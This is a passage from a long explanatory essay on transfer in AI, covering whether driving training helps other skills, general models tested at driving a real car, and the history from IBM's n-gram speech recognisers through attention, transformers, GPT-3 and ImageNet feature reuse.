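This is good evidence that practice with space and distance helps a model learn to interpret traffic. But it shows transfer into driving, not from driving to other skills. The models that began with spatial questions also received extra training, and the same amount of extra driving data might have helped as much.

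The second comparison did keep total training equal, according to Gong and colleagues. They set several ways of building one model for all four domains against specialists, each trained on spatial questions and then, except for the spatial specialist, on its own domain:

| Training | Spatial | Driving | Drones | Robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 72.5 | 72.6 | 54.3 | 58.1 |
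| All data mixed together | 68.0 | 65.3 | 45.7 | 56.8 |
| One domain after another | 67.6 | 70.1 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| Specialists merged, then robot tasks | 78.5 | 72.0 | 50.9 | 59.7 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 79.1 | 72.1 | 54.1 | 60.0 |

A model trained on all the data mixed together did worse in every domain than that domain's specialist model. Gong and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which a batch of driving examples pushes a weight up, a batch of drone examples pushes it back down, and the network settles on a compromise that suits neither domain. Training on one domain after another avoids this but causes forgetting, because nothing protects the older skill while the network learns the new one.

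The solution was to train the spatial, driving and drone specialists separately and then merge their weights. The simplest way to merge weights is to average them. For example, a weight might be 0.50 in the starting model, 0.60 in the driving specialist and 0.46 in the drone specialist. The average of the two specialists is 0.53, which keeps less than a third of the increase from driving training and reverses the decrease from drone training. Averaging the models gave a driving score of 66.6.

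A better procedure chooses weights so that each layer of the merged network responds to a specialist's usual inputs much as that specialist would. It estimates those inputs from how the specialist's weights changed, so it needs no training data. With this procedure, the merged model scored 72.9 on driving, about the same as the specialist. After the final training on robot tasks, it remained slightly below the specialists in driving and drones, but above them in the other two domains.

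One result supports the idea that training on driving improves other skills. Merging raised the score on spatial questions from 72.5 to 76.7 before the model had any robot training, so the driving and drone specialists must have contributed something useful. Because both were merged together, it is unknown how much of the gain came from driving. The same kinds of data had the opposite effect when the model learned the domains in sequence, and the spatial score ended at 67.6. The effect of driving on related skills therefore seems to depend heavily on how the training is arranged.

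Training on driving and drones helped less with robot tasks. A model that learned driving and drones first scored 59.0 on robot tasks, while one that went straight from spatial questions to robot tasks scored 58.1.

### Answers about a scene and control of a machine

Nearly all of the scores from Xiaomi and from Gong and colleagues come from questions about pictures and videos. A model that correctly points to the handle of a spoon may still be unable to grasp it with a gripper. A model can also score much higher on such tests just by learning what kind of answer they expect.

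In *Towards Zero-Shot Transfer Across Embodiments For Driving VLAs*, Azevedo, Sabatini and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to plan routes made it much worse at answering questions about traffic scenes. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a vision-language model that also outputs actions.) Before this training, their model with 2 billion weights answered 29.2% of questions correctly on nuScenes-QA, a test about traffic scenes. It answered 11.1% correctly after training on one driving dataset, and 7.0% with a second. When they added nuScenes-QA questions, which made up about a tenth of all the training examples, the score rose to 60.2%. They expected a high score because the model had practised that exact format.

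Training a model to plan a car's route made it worse at answering questions about driving, so a model can lose even a closely related skill. Large gains on question-answering tests also deserve some suspicion. Gong and colleagues list nuScenes-QA and two similar collections among their training data, and the average driving score in their comparisons comes from tests with the same three names.

Driving skills are hard to transfer even from one car to another. A network trained with one set of cameras learns that an object at a certain height in the picture is, say, 20 metres away. If another car's camera is half a metre higher, the same object appears elsewhere in the picture and the network misjudges its distance. Azevedo and colleagues added a side task in which the network had to draw a rough overhead map of the vehicles around it. For a model trained on a single dataset, this cut the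 average error with unfamiliar cameras by 10.1%. The benefit shrank as they added datasets from other cars, presumably because the network was learning much the same thing from the more varied data.

Li Auto, another Chinese carmaker, tested several models on following written directions through simulated buildings. The Xiaomi model has some of the best published scores on driving questions, but in Li Auto's report, *ME-VLM* (2026), it had the lowest success rates of any model compared, at 2.7% on one collection of routes and 3.8% on another. Li Auto's own larger model succeeded on 45.8% and 42.6% of the routes, but Li Auto had trained it on walking routes prepared from the same two collections. The gap is therefore evidence that practice on the task itself helps. The results give no sign that training on driving questions taught the Xiaomi model to find its way indoors.

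### General models at the wheel

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested transfer in the other direction, from general training to driving. It connected four general-purpose models to a real Toyota Corolla and had each try to drive round a course of cones in an empty car park. The models' developers sold them for writing, programming and similar work, and the experiment involved no further training.

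The course was 127 metres long, with one left turn, two right turns, some gentle bends and a parking area at the end. A model could get the latest camera images, set the steering, speed and duration of a movement, or stop the car. Openpilot, an existing driver-assistance program, turned the driving commands into movements of the steering wheel and pedals. A person in the driver's seat kept a foot over the brake.

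The car kept moving while the model worked out its next command. At one metre per second, a five-second delay puts the car five metres past where the picture was taken. Each model had up to three attempts in a single conversation, and after a failure the experimenters asked it to review what had gone wrong.

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt | Median delay before a movement command |
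|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | Not needed | 4.9 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 seconds |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 seconds |

The percentages are the share of the course that the car covered while staying within 4 metres of the centre line. This limit is generous, and a 3-metre limit would reduce the score for Astra's first attempt from 49% to 17%.

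Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first turn, usually because the model steered to the wrong side of a line of cones. Sol tried to tell left from right by the cones' colours, which had no meaning. It correctly identified this mistake in its review after the second attempt, but its third attempt ended in the same place. In its own review, Astra proposed driving more slowly near bends. On its second attempt it drove at 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second and requested camera images 33 times instead of 13. It reached the parking area in 4 minutes and 44 seconds, a drive that would take a person less than a minute.

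The set-up partly caused the failures. The car could turn only in a wide curve, with a radius of about 16 metres at the usual wheel angle, and the instructions described it as even less agile than it was. Each model also had only one independent trial, since later attempts built on earlier ones. The models ran in different software, with the two GPT models in Codex, Claude in Claude Code and Grok in Cursor. The ranking might change in a second trial. But one completed course shows that a general model can steer a real car through a short route at walking pace without the experimenters teaching it to drive.

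It doesn't show where the ability came from. Ramabadran and colleagues think these models probably had little training on driving, but the developers don't publish their training data, and a large collection of text and images from the web is bound to include a good deal about roads and cars.

As a driver, Astra was not obviously ahead of ALVINN, a neural network from the 1980s. ALVINN's first version steered a van at a similar speed along a path about three times as long as the cone course. However, the cone course was harder to interpret than a single path, and Astra can do thousands of other things.

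General models seem to do better when they have time to reason. Azevedo and colleagues report results on a collection of rare traffic situations, in which a model plans the next few seconds of driving and scores higher for routes that human raters preferred. Gemini 3 Pro, a general model from Google, scored 4.61. The small model that Azevedo and colleagues trained on two driving datasets scored 4.62, and an entry based on Alpamayo 1.5, a model built for driving, scored 4.31. The small model gained a clear lead, with a score of 5.15, only when it was given the extra task of drawing a map from above.

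Azevedo and colleagues take this as a sign that driving needs specialised training. They have a point, because even without the map task, their model's routes were closer than Gemini's to those of human drivers. Still, the near tie in the ratings is striking because Gemini had not been fine-tuned for the test, although it is also a far larger model.

### Waymo's general models

Waymo has applied general models to driving on a commercial scale. Its engineers built on Gemini to make EMMA, a research model that plans a route from camera images. Azevedo and colleagues cite EMMA among the evidence that starting from a pretrained language model improves driving, including in places the training data didn't cover. Waymo also says it used Gemini to train the part of its taxis' software that interprets unusual scenes.

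In February 2026 Waymo announced a simulator based on Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind. A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change, and Genie 3 learned to do this from a very wide range of videos. Waymo adapted it to produce the camera and laser readings its cars would receive, so that engineers can simulate events the fleet has almost never encountered, such as a tornado.

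General training would plausibly help most here, because a taxi company with hundreds of millions of miles of recordings has little use for more pictures of ordinary traffic but may have no recording of a tornado. However, these are Waymo's descriptions of its own products. Without figures for taxis that lack Gemini's contribution, outsiders can't tell how much of the safety record described earlier depends on it.

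### Carmakers on robots

Tesla makes the boldest claim about how far work on driving transfers to other tasks. It has presented its humanoid robot, Optimus, as an extension of its cars since announcing it in 2021, reasoning that a self-driving car is already a robot on wheels. In 2022 its engineers said that Optimus used the same type of network as the cars to work out which parts of the space around it were occupied, but that they had needed to collect new training data for the robot.

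If that account is right, Optimus uses a method, some software and a team of engineers from Tesla's driving program. That could save years of work, but it doesn't show that training a network on driving makes the robot better at handling objects. To show that, Tesla would have to compare Optimus with a version whose network was never trained on driving data. Its public presentations have offered demonstrations instead.

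The Chinese carmakers have at least published measurements. Li Auto reports that its larger model averaged 70.2 on five tests of driving questions, and says the results suggest that skills carry over between tasks. But the model's training data included driving, indoor walking and robot tasks, so good scores in each would be expected. Li Auto doesn't compare versions trained with and without driving data. *ME-VLM* also cites Xiaomi's work as revealing positive transfer between driving and robotics, but doesn't mention that training on driving data alone lowered Xiaomi's robot scores.

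### Which way skill moves

The evidence that general training improves driving is stronger than the evidence that training on driving improves other skills. A model with no special preparation finished the cone course, another nearly tied with a driving-trained model on rare situations, and driving scores were much higher after practice on indoor spatial questions. I don't think any of these is a clean experiment on its own, but they used different models and tests and support the same conclusion.

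The best-supported gains in other skills from training on driving are a point or two on question-answering tests, and they appear only when the model also trains on the other task. Training on driving alone made Xiaomi's model worse at robot tasks. In the one study that controlled real robot arms, nearly all of the benefit came from data recorded by small robots moving through offices and along pavements, and adding road-driving data changed almost nothing.

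Training on driving may improve other skills less than general training improves driving, because general data already contains much of what an unusual road scene requires, such as what an ambulance looks like or what a sign says, while road footage contains very little about objects like cups and drawers. Driving mainly teaches a model where things are and how the view changes with movement, which it can also learn from many other sources.

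Driving data could still be useful to a robot. Yang and colleagues had only one road dataset, and the companies with the most driving footage have not published the experiment that would settle the question. It would involve training a robot arm on a fixed number of examples, replacing some of them with road driving, and counting the successful grasps over several hundred trials.

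## Speech recognition, translation and the language model

Training a network to drive seems to add little to its other skills. Speech recognition contributed more to general AI, because one of its components, the language model, later developed into general-purpose systems. Early language models were narrow tools, tables of word counts that helped a recogniser choose between sentences that sounded alike.

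### DARPA's speech programme

In 1971 a study group under the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed five years of research on understanding speech, and DARPA paid for it. *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, by Raj Reddy, lists the program's unusually specific targets: a system should accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a restricted grammar, and make fewer than 10% semantic errors, meaning errors about what the speaker wanted. Reddy led the group at Carnegie Mellon, which deliberately built a series of throwaway systems instead of carefully planning a single one.

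Hearsay-I, from 1972, resembled CALO in its design. Separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning proposed words and checked one another's proposals. The system got 45% of the words wrong across a range of tasks.

James Baker, a doctoral student in the group, replaced the modules with a single probability model and called his system Dragon. In *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Baker (1975) treated speech as a hidden Markov process, a chain of states that a listener can't observe, such as the successive sounds of a word. Each state produces a measurable signal with some probability, and the next state depends only on the current one. Dragon combined grammar, pronunciation and acoustics in one network of these states and searched it for the path that best explained the recording. In tests with vocabularies of 24 to 194 words, it identified 83% of the words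 but only 49% of whole utterances.

Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre and Reddy demonstrated in 1976, met DARPA's targets, with a semantic error rate of 5% on a vocabulary of 1,011 words. It kept Dragon's single network but followed only the most promising paths through it, which made it much faster. Harpy dropped Dragon's probabilities for moving from one state to the next, so it treated all allowed sentences as equally likely. The programme's most successful system therefore had no probabilistic language model, the component that matters most for the later history.

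In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), Frederick Jelinek, who ran a competing group at IBM, calls Dragon clearly the best of the programme's systems. He gives no scores, and Reddy's figures favour Harpy. Jelinek was probably judging Dragon by its method, which was close to his own.

### Choosing the most probable sentence

IBM started its speech group in 1972. By Jelinek's account, it did so because it worried that computers would soon be fast enough for every customer, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of computing. Jelinek came from Cornell University for a summer job and ended up running the group. He and his colleague Lalit Bahl had written their doctoral theses on information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. They treated the speaker's words as a message that a noisy channel had turned into sound.

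Let *A* be the sound and *W* a sequence of words. The recogniser should choose the *W* that is most probable given *A*. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, splits this into parts that are easier to estimate:

P(*W* given *A*) = P(*A* given *W*) × P(*W*) / P(*A*)

P(*A*) is the same for every candidate sentence, so the recogniser can ignore it and choose the *W* with the largest value of

P(*A* given *W*) × P(*W*)

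The first factor, the acoustic model, is the probability that a given sequence of words would produce the recorded sound. The second, the language model, is the probability that someone would say those words. IBM's group coined both terms. Suppose someone says "we had dinner at eight". "We had dinner at ate" sounds the same, so the acoustic model can't distinguish them. If the language model makes the first sentence 500 times more probable, the recogniser chooses it.

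Baker had developed much the same approach at Carnegie Mellon with DARPA funding, and his thesis describes IBM's recogniser as already searching for the most probable word sequence. The two groups partly merged when IBM hired Baker and his wife Janet, also a speech researcher, before they had their doctorates. Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* traces hidden Markov models, which neither group invented, to government-funded work on cryptography in the 1960s.

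### N-grams and perplexity

IBM's first recogniser handled only sentences from a small artificial grammar, so the group knew the exact probability of each one. Around 1978 the group moved to sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a 5,000-word vocabulary, and had to estimate P(*W*) for real English. A linguist in the group had promised to "make a little grammar" but never did. John Cocke, a computer designer at IBM, suggested trigrams instead.

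An *n*-gram model predicts each word from the *n* − 1 words before it, so a trigram model uses the previous two. The probabilities come from counting word sequences in text. If "please give" occurs 80 times in a collection of letters and "please give me" occurs 60 times, the estimated probability of "me" after "please give" is 60/80, or 0.75. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words.

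Counting fails for anything that the collection happens to lack. If "please give him" never occurs, its probability is zero, and the recogniser will get the phrase wrong however clearly somebody says it. IBM's solution was to mix in shorter counts:

P = λ₃ × (trigram frequency) + λ₂ × (bigram frequency) + λ₁ × (single-word frequency)

The three weights add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that "him" never follows "please give", follows "give" 5% of the time, and makes up 0.2% of all words. The probability of "him" after "please give" is then 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.002, or about 1.5%.

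The group also needed to measure how hard a text is to predict, and introduced perplexity. For *N* words, it is

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

where the *p*s are the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64. Its cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely words each time. A better model of the same text has a lower perplexity.

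Jelinek used this measure to argue that DARPA's task had been easy. He put the perplexity of its sentences at 2, against 7 for IBM's first artificial grammar. His examples are questions about ships, while Reddy's team tested Harpy on requests for documents, so the figure may not fit Harpy exactly. But a perplexity that low would explain why Harpy could do without word probabilities, because the sound is usually enough to decide between two choices.

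Many experts doubted that such a crude model could be useful. Linguists knew that no natural language follows rules as simple as a Markov process. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014), by Xuedong Huang, Baker and Reddy, argues that the model is an approximation and doesn't depend on any assumption about what language is. Most leading recognisers still used *n*-grams when that article appeared, more than thirty years after IBM adopted them.

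### The same formula for translation

In the mid-1980s Jelinek and his colleague Robert Mercer considered applying their methods to translation and the stock market. They started on translation in 1987, with almost the same formula. To translate a French sentence *F*, a program chooses the English sentence *E* with the largest value of P(*F* given *E*) × P(*E*). The first factor favors English words that could have produced the French ones, and the second, the language model, largely determines their order.

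In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) tested how well a language model captures word order by cutting English sentences into single words and having a program put them back together. The program used a trigram model that IBM had built for a speech recogniser. It restored 24 of 38 short sentences exactly and kept the meaning of another eight. The failures included "In our missions research organization has two", from a sentence that began "In our organization research has two missions". The experiment reused a trained component unchanged in a new application, which never happened with any of MYCIN's medical rules.

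For the translation experiment, the team trained new models on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in English and French. In these models, "hear" usually corresponds to "bravo", because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!" With a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, the program translated 48% of 73 new sentences acceptably, while 37% of its translations were ungrammatical. Correcting its output took about 60% fewer keystrokes than typing the translations from scratch.

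A reviewer for a 1988 conference rejected the paper presenting the first results, remarking that "the crude force of computers is not science". But statistical methods later came to dominate translation.

### From counts to word vectors

An *n*-gram model treats every word as a separate label, so training it on "the cat is walking in the bedroom" teaches it nothing about "a dog was running in a room". Longer contexts don't help much, since most long sequences never occur twice. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ possible ten-word sequences.

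*A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003), from the University of Montreal, describes a network that gives each word a list of up to 100 numbers, called a vector, and predicts the next word from the vectors of the few words before it. Training adjusts the vectors along with the rest of the network. Because "cat" and "dog" appear in similar contexts, they end up with similar vectors, so what the network learns from a sentence about one also applies to the other.

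On about a million words of varied English text, the network averaged with a trigram model had a perplexity of 252, compared with 312 for the best *n*-gram model. On 14 million words of Associated Press news, the gap was smaller, 109 to 117, and training took three weeks on 40 processors. The network also improved when it used four previous words instead of two, but the *n*-gram models didn't.

Bengio and colleagues mention speech recognition and translation as likely uses for their network, but they tested only how well it predicted text.

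### The bottleneck and attention

By 2014 several groups were translating with a pair of neural networks. The first, the encoder, read the source sentence one word at a time and updated a list of numbers after each word. The final list was supposed to hold the meaning of the whole sentence, and the second network, the decoder, wrote the translation from it. The list was the same length for a sentence of fifty words as for one of five, so the encoder had to fit more information into the same space when the sentence was longer, and translation quality fell sharply on long sentences.

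Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed this bottleneck by letting the decoder look back at the source sentence before writing each word:

1. The encoder reads the sentence forwards and backwards and stores a separate vector for every word. Each vector describes the word together with its surroundings.
2. Before the decoder writes a word, a small network compares the decoder's current state with each stored vector and gives it a score for relevance.
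3. The program turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of word *j* is exp(score *j*) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all the words.
4. It multiplies each stored vector by its weight and adds the results together.
5. The decoder chooses the next word from this sum, its own state and the word it wrote last.

When the decoder translates "the man sleeps" into French, it must first choose *le*, *la*, *les* or *l'* for "the". If the scores for the three English words are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Most of the information comes from "the", but enough comes from "man" for the decoder to choose *l'*, because the next word will be *homme*. Since every step is ordinary arithmetic, training can adjust the scoring network along with everything else, without engineers specifying which words correspond.

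"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" reported translation quality in BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. From English to French, a network without attention scored 17.82 and one with attention scored 26.75, which rose to 28.45 with longer training. Moses, a conventional statistical system, scored higher, at 33.30, partly because the networks' vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, the network that had trained longest scored 36.15 and Moses 35.63.

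Attention improved the translation of long sentences most. One test sentence said that a doctor may admit a patient to a hospital "based on his status as a health care worker". The network without attention translated the beginning well, but replaced the quoted phrase with one meaning "based on his state of health".

### The transformer

Networks with attention still read a sentence one word at a time, which wasted hardware that could do thousands of calculations at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google, 2017) introduced the transformer, a design that kept attention but dropped the word-by-word reading.

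In a transformer, the words of a sentence attend to one another. Each word produces three vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update the word "it", for example, the network multiplies the query of "it" with the key of every word in the sentence, turns the results into weights as before, and adds up the values in those proportions. If "it" refers to a van mentioned twenty words earlier, the information arrives in one step. A network that reads in sequence has to carry it through all twenty. The formula for all the words at once is

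attention = softmax(*QKᵀ* / √*d*) *V*

where *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of the queries, keys and values, softmax is the conversion into weights, and *d* is the length of a key, which was 64. Multiplying two random vectors of this length typically gives numbers around 8 in size, and softmax would then put nearly all the weight on one word and leave training with almost nothing to adjust. Dividing by √64 brings the numbers back to about 1. The network runs eight such comparisons side by side in each layer, so one can follow grammar while another follows meaning. It also adds a pattern of numbers to each word to mark its position, since nothing else in the design depends on word order.

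To train a transformer to generate text, the program hides later words by setting their attention weights to zero. The network can then learn to predict every word of a text at the same time, each from the words before it.

| System | English to German (BLEU) | English to French (BLEU) | Calculations to train for French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier single model | 26.03 | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
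| Best earlier group of models | 26.36 | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Small transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Large transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The large transformer trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. It beat the best earlier ensemble of models at English-to-French translation by only half a BLEU point, but used about a fiftieth of the computation to train. The reduction in computation mattered more than the higher score, because it meant that someone with a large budget could train a far bigger network on far more text.

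### Why predicting text rewards broad knowledge

Suppose a network is learning to predict the last word of "The capital of Australia is Canberra". A trigram model would use only the words "Australia is". A network that uses all the preceding words but hasn't stored which city is the capital might give ten cities equal probability, for a perplexity of 10 on that word. A network that has stored it might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.9, for a perplexity of about 1.1. Training lowers perplexity, so it pushes the network towards storing the fact.

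By contrast, once a network trained to steer can find the road and the obstacles, almost nothing else it could learn about the world would reduce its error. A van's camera may record a road sign to Canberra, for example, but a network that knows what Canberra is will produce the same steering angle as one that doesn't. Exceptions, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, are rare in recordings of driving.

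People have written about nearly everything, so a network needs some knowledge of many subjects to predict the next word well. It needs some arithmetic to predict the end of a sum, and some medicine to predict the diagnosis after a list of symptoms. Text also includes examples of whole tasks, such as web pages that print an English sentence followed by its French translation. A network that predicts the French well has to translate. The training also needs no labels, because the next word is already in the text.

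Next-word prediction alone can't explain the breadth of modern language models, since IBM's trigram models had essentially the same objective in the 1970s and never acquired any breadth. They used only the previous two words and stored only counts, so they couldn't make most of the possible improvements in prediction. Most words in a text also depend more on grammar and style than on knowledge, and learning any single fact improves average prediction very slightly. A network needs a long context, many weights and an enormous amount of text before these small gains add up to much. The objective also rewards imitating people's mistakes along with their knowledge.

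### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI tested whether a model trained only to predict text could perform other language tasks. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) describes GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion weights trained on the text of about eight million web pages. Without further training, it answered questions about a passage as well as three of four comparison systems, which had learned from more than 127,000 examples. It summarized and translated poorly. Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and its English-to-French translations scored 5 BLEU.

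GPT-3, the 2020 model behind InstructGPT, was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and learned from much more text. According to OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, users could show it a task by putting a few dozen examples in the prompt, without changing its weights. Given such examples, GPT-3 scored 32.6 BLEU translating from English to French. The large transformer had scored 41.8 after training on 36 million sentence pairs, whereas GPT-3 was not trained on any data prepared for translation. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time, three-digit numbers about 80% of the time, and five-digit numbers less than 10% of the time.

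OpenAI found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions in the training text, so memorised answers can't explain much of GPT-3's result on them. GPT-3 also failed at some tasks that look easy, such as judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, where it did no better than chance. The training text certainly contained translations and worked sums, so GPT-3 was "not trained for" translation or arithmetic only in the sense that nobody had selected those examples or built a system around them. That is still a large difference from SACON, which had 170 hand-written rules, and ALVINN, which had a separate network for each type of road.

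By late 2026, general-purpose models pretrained this way could write software and interpret pictures, and one of them, GPT-6 Astra, could steer a real car around a short course.

### How much depended on speech and translation

The idea of predicting text arose independently of speech recognition. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, generated imitation English from the probabilities of word pairs. Bengio and colleagues cite work from 1996 in which Jürgen Schmidhuber used a neural network to predict the next character of a text to compress it. Somebody would probably have trained large networks to predict text even if IBM had never built a speech recogniser.

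Speech recognition gave people a practical reason to improve language models during decades when the models had few other uses. It also produced perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and a supply of text. In 1987 Jelinek asked DARPA to support a large shared collection of American English. This led to the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which has distributed speech and text to researchers ever since.

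Attention owes more to its application, translation. Translation makes the bottleneck obvious because the output must reproduce every detail of a long sentence in a different order, and the BLEU score drops as soon as details go missing. Still, "Attention Is All You Need" lists uses of attention in reading comprehension and summarising from the following years, and these tasks could have exposed the same weakness a little later.

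The transformer had close rivals. The best earlier group of models in the table used convolution, in which each layer combines neighbouring words, and like the transformer, it processed all the words of a sentence in parallel. Pretraining was also useful without the transformer. ELMo, a 2018 language model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, read text in sequence and improved the best results on six language tasks. Without the transformer, general language models would probably have come later and cost more, though it's hard to say by how much.

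Universities and companies both made essential advances. The Dragon speech recogniser came from Carnegie Mellon, and the neural language model and attention came largely from Montreal. IBM developed the *n*-gram recogniser and statistical translation, Google the transformer, and OpenAI the GPT models. Researchers who moved between universities and companies took a good deal of knowledge with them. Jelinek left IBM for Johns Hopkins University, where he started a summer workshop that trained many younger researchers. Baker co-founded Dragon Systems in 1982, and the Saras Institute credits the company with releasing the first general-purpose commercial dictation program in 1997.

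IBM had working language models about forty years before GPT-3, but this gave it no lasting lead. It had published the methods, and the gains from scale came much later. Some of its best people had also left the field. Mercer and Peter Brown, the first author of the translation paper, moved to the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies in 1993, and at least ten former members of the speech group eventually worked there.

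## Image recognition and reusable features

Later systems mostly borrowed methods from speech recognition and translation, and trained new weights from scratch. In image recognition, researchers reused the trained weights from one task on many others. Most of these weights came from networks trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

### ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li began the ImageNet collection at Princeton University and continued it at Stanford. She and her colleagues wanted labelled photographs for most English nouns. As late as 2010, the leading benchmark, PASCAL VOC, had only 20 categories and about 20,000 pictures. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how the team built something much larger:

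1. The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and places each group under a broader one.
2. For each category, the team collected pictures from several search engines. An engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the team added broader words ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.
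3. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged whether each picture showed the right thing. Several workers checked each picture, and difficult categories such as Burmese cats needed more votes than easy ones such as cats.

By August 2014 ImageNet had 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories. In a check of 80 categories, 99.7% of the labels were correct.

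The annual contest, which began in 2010, used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. Its stated purpose was to help people search and label photographs. A program made five guesses for each test picture, and the organisers counted an error if none matched the label. They allowed five guesses because a photograph may show several things but has only one label.

### The Toronto network

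The winners in 2010 and 2011 used features that people had designed, such as summaries of the edge directions in small patches of a picture. Only the classifier that worked on these features learned from data. Their error rates were 28.2% and 25.8%.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet competition with a neural network, now called AlexNet, that learned its own features. Its error rate was 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training pictures. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo with hand-designed features, had 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner.

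AlexNet was a convolutional network. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the results. For example, a filter with a weight of −1 on the left and +1 on the right detects vertical edges. Its output is 0 where both pixels have a brightness of 100, and 150 where the brightness jumps from 50 to 200. The network uses the same filter everywhere, so it doesn't have to learn to detect edges separately in each part of the picture.

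The Toronto team's network, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, had 60 million weights, about 1,600 times as many as ALVINN. The team trained it on graphics processors. To stop it from memorising its training pictures, they used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step.

The vast majority of entries in 2013 were convolutional networks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rates as 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest. A trained person's error rate is about 5%.

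### How to reuse a trained network

The filters in the first layer of an image network nearly always detect patches of colour and edges at particular angles. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) remark in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that researchers who get anything else suspect a software bug. The last layer has one unit for each category, so it can't be reused for a task with different categories.

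Suppose a biologist has 6,000 labelled photographs of 200 bird species. That is far too few to train 60 million weights from scratch, but she can reuse AlexNet:

1. She removes the last layer.
2. She puts each photograph through the remaining layers, which turn it into 4,096 numbers. These are its features.
3. She trains a new last layer to predict the species from the features. It needs one weight for each combination of feature and species, or about 819,000 in all.
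4. She either leaves the older layers frozen, meaning that their weights don't change, or fine-tunes them on the birds as well.

Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, tested this at Berkeley with their own copy of AlexNet, keeping the old layers frozen. On a standard set of 200 bird species, the reused features reached 58.8% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier system, which also located parts of the bird's body. Combining AlexNet's features with another method of locating body parts raised accuracy to 65.0%.

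AlexNet's features also worked for scenes such as diners and mosques, although it had learned to recognise objects. Accuracy on 397 kinds of scene was 40.9%, compared with 38.0% for the best earlier system. In a third test, a classifier learned office objects from Amazon's product photographs and was tested on webcam pictures. It was right 11% of the time with a common type of hand-designed feature and 52% with AlexNet's features.

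Donahue and colleagues released their network's weights, with software that processed about 40 pictures a second on an ordinary computer. Other laboratories could therefore use the features without owning a graphics processor or training a large network. The National Science Foundation, the US Defense Department and Toyota helped fund the group.

In Stockholm, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, ran similar tests with OverFeat, a network from New York University that had also learned from ImageNet. They compared it with systems that specialists had built for each task:

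| Task | Best specialised system | Reused features | Reused features, with altered copies of the training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (PASCAL VOC) | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| Indoor scenes | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| Birds | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Flowers | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |

The simplest version beat the specialised systems only on the object task, the one closest to ImageNet. It beat them on all four tasks once the group added cropped and rotated copies of the training pictures and rescaled the features. The extra copies might have helped the specialised systems too, so the last column may overstate the advantage of the features. Still, one network did well on every task, while the specialised system for indoor scenes took weeks to build detectors for that task alone.

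### Layers and distance

Yosinski and colleagues measured how far up a network general features go. They split ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into halves A and B, with about 645,000 pictures each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first few layers of the A network into a new one, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B. If the copied layers were general, the new network should have matched the one trained entirely on B, which classified 62.5% of pictures correctly.

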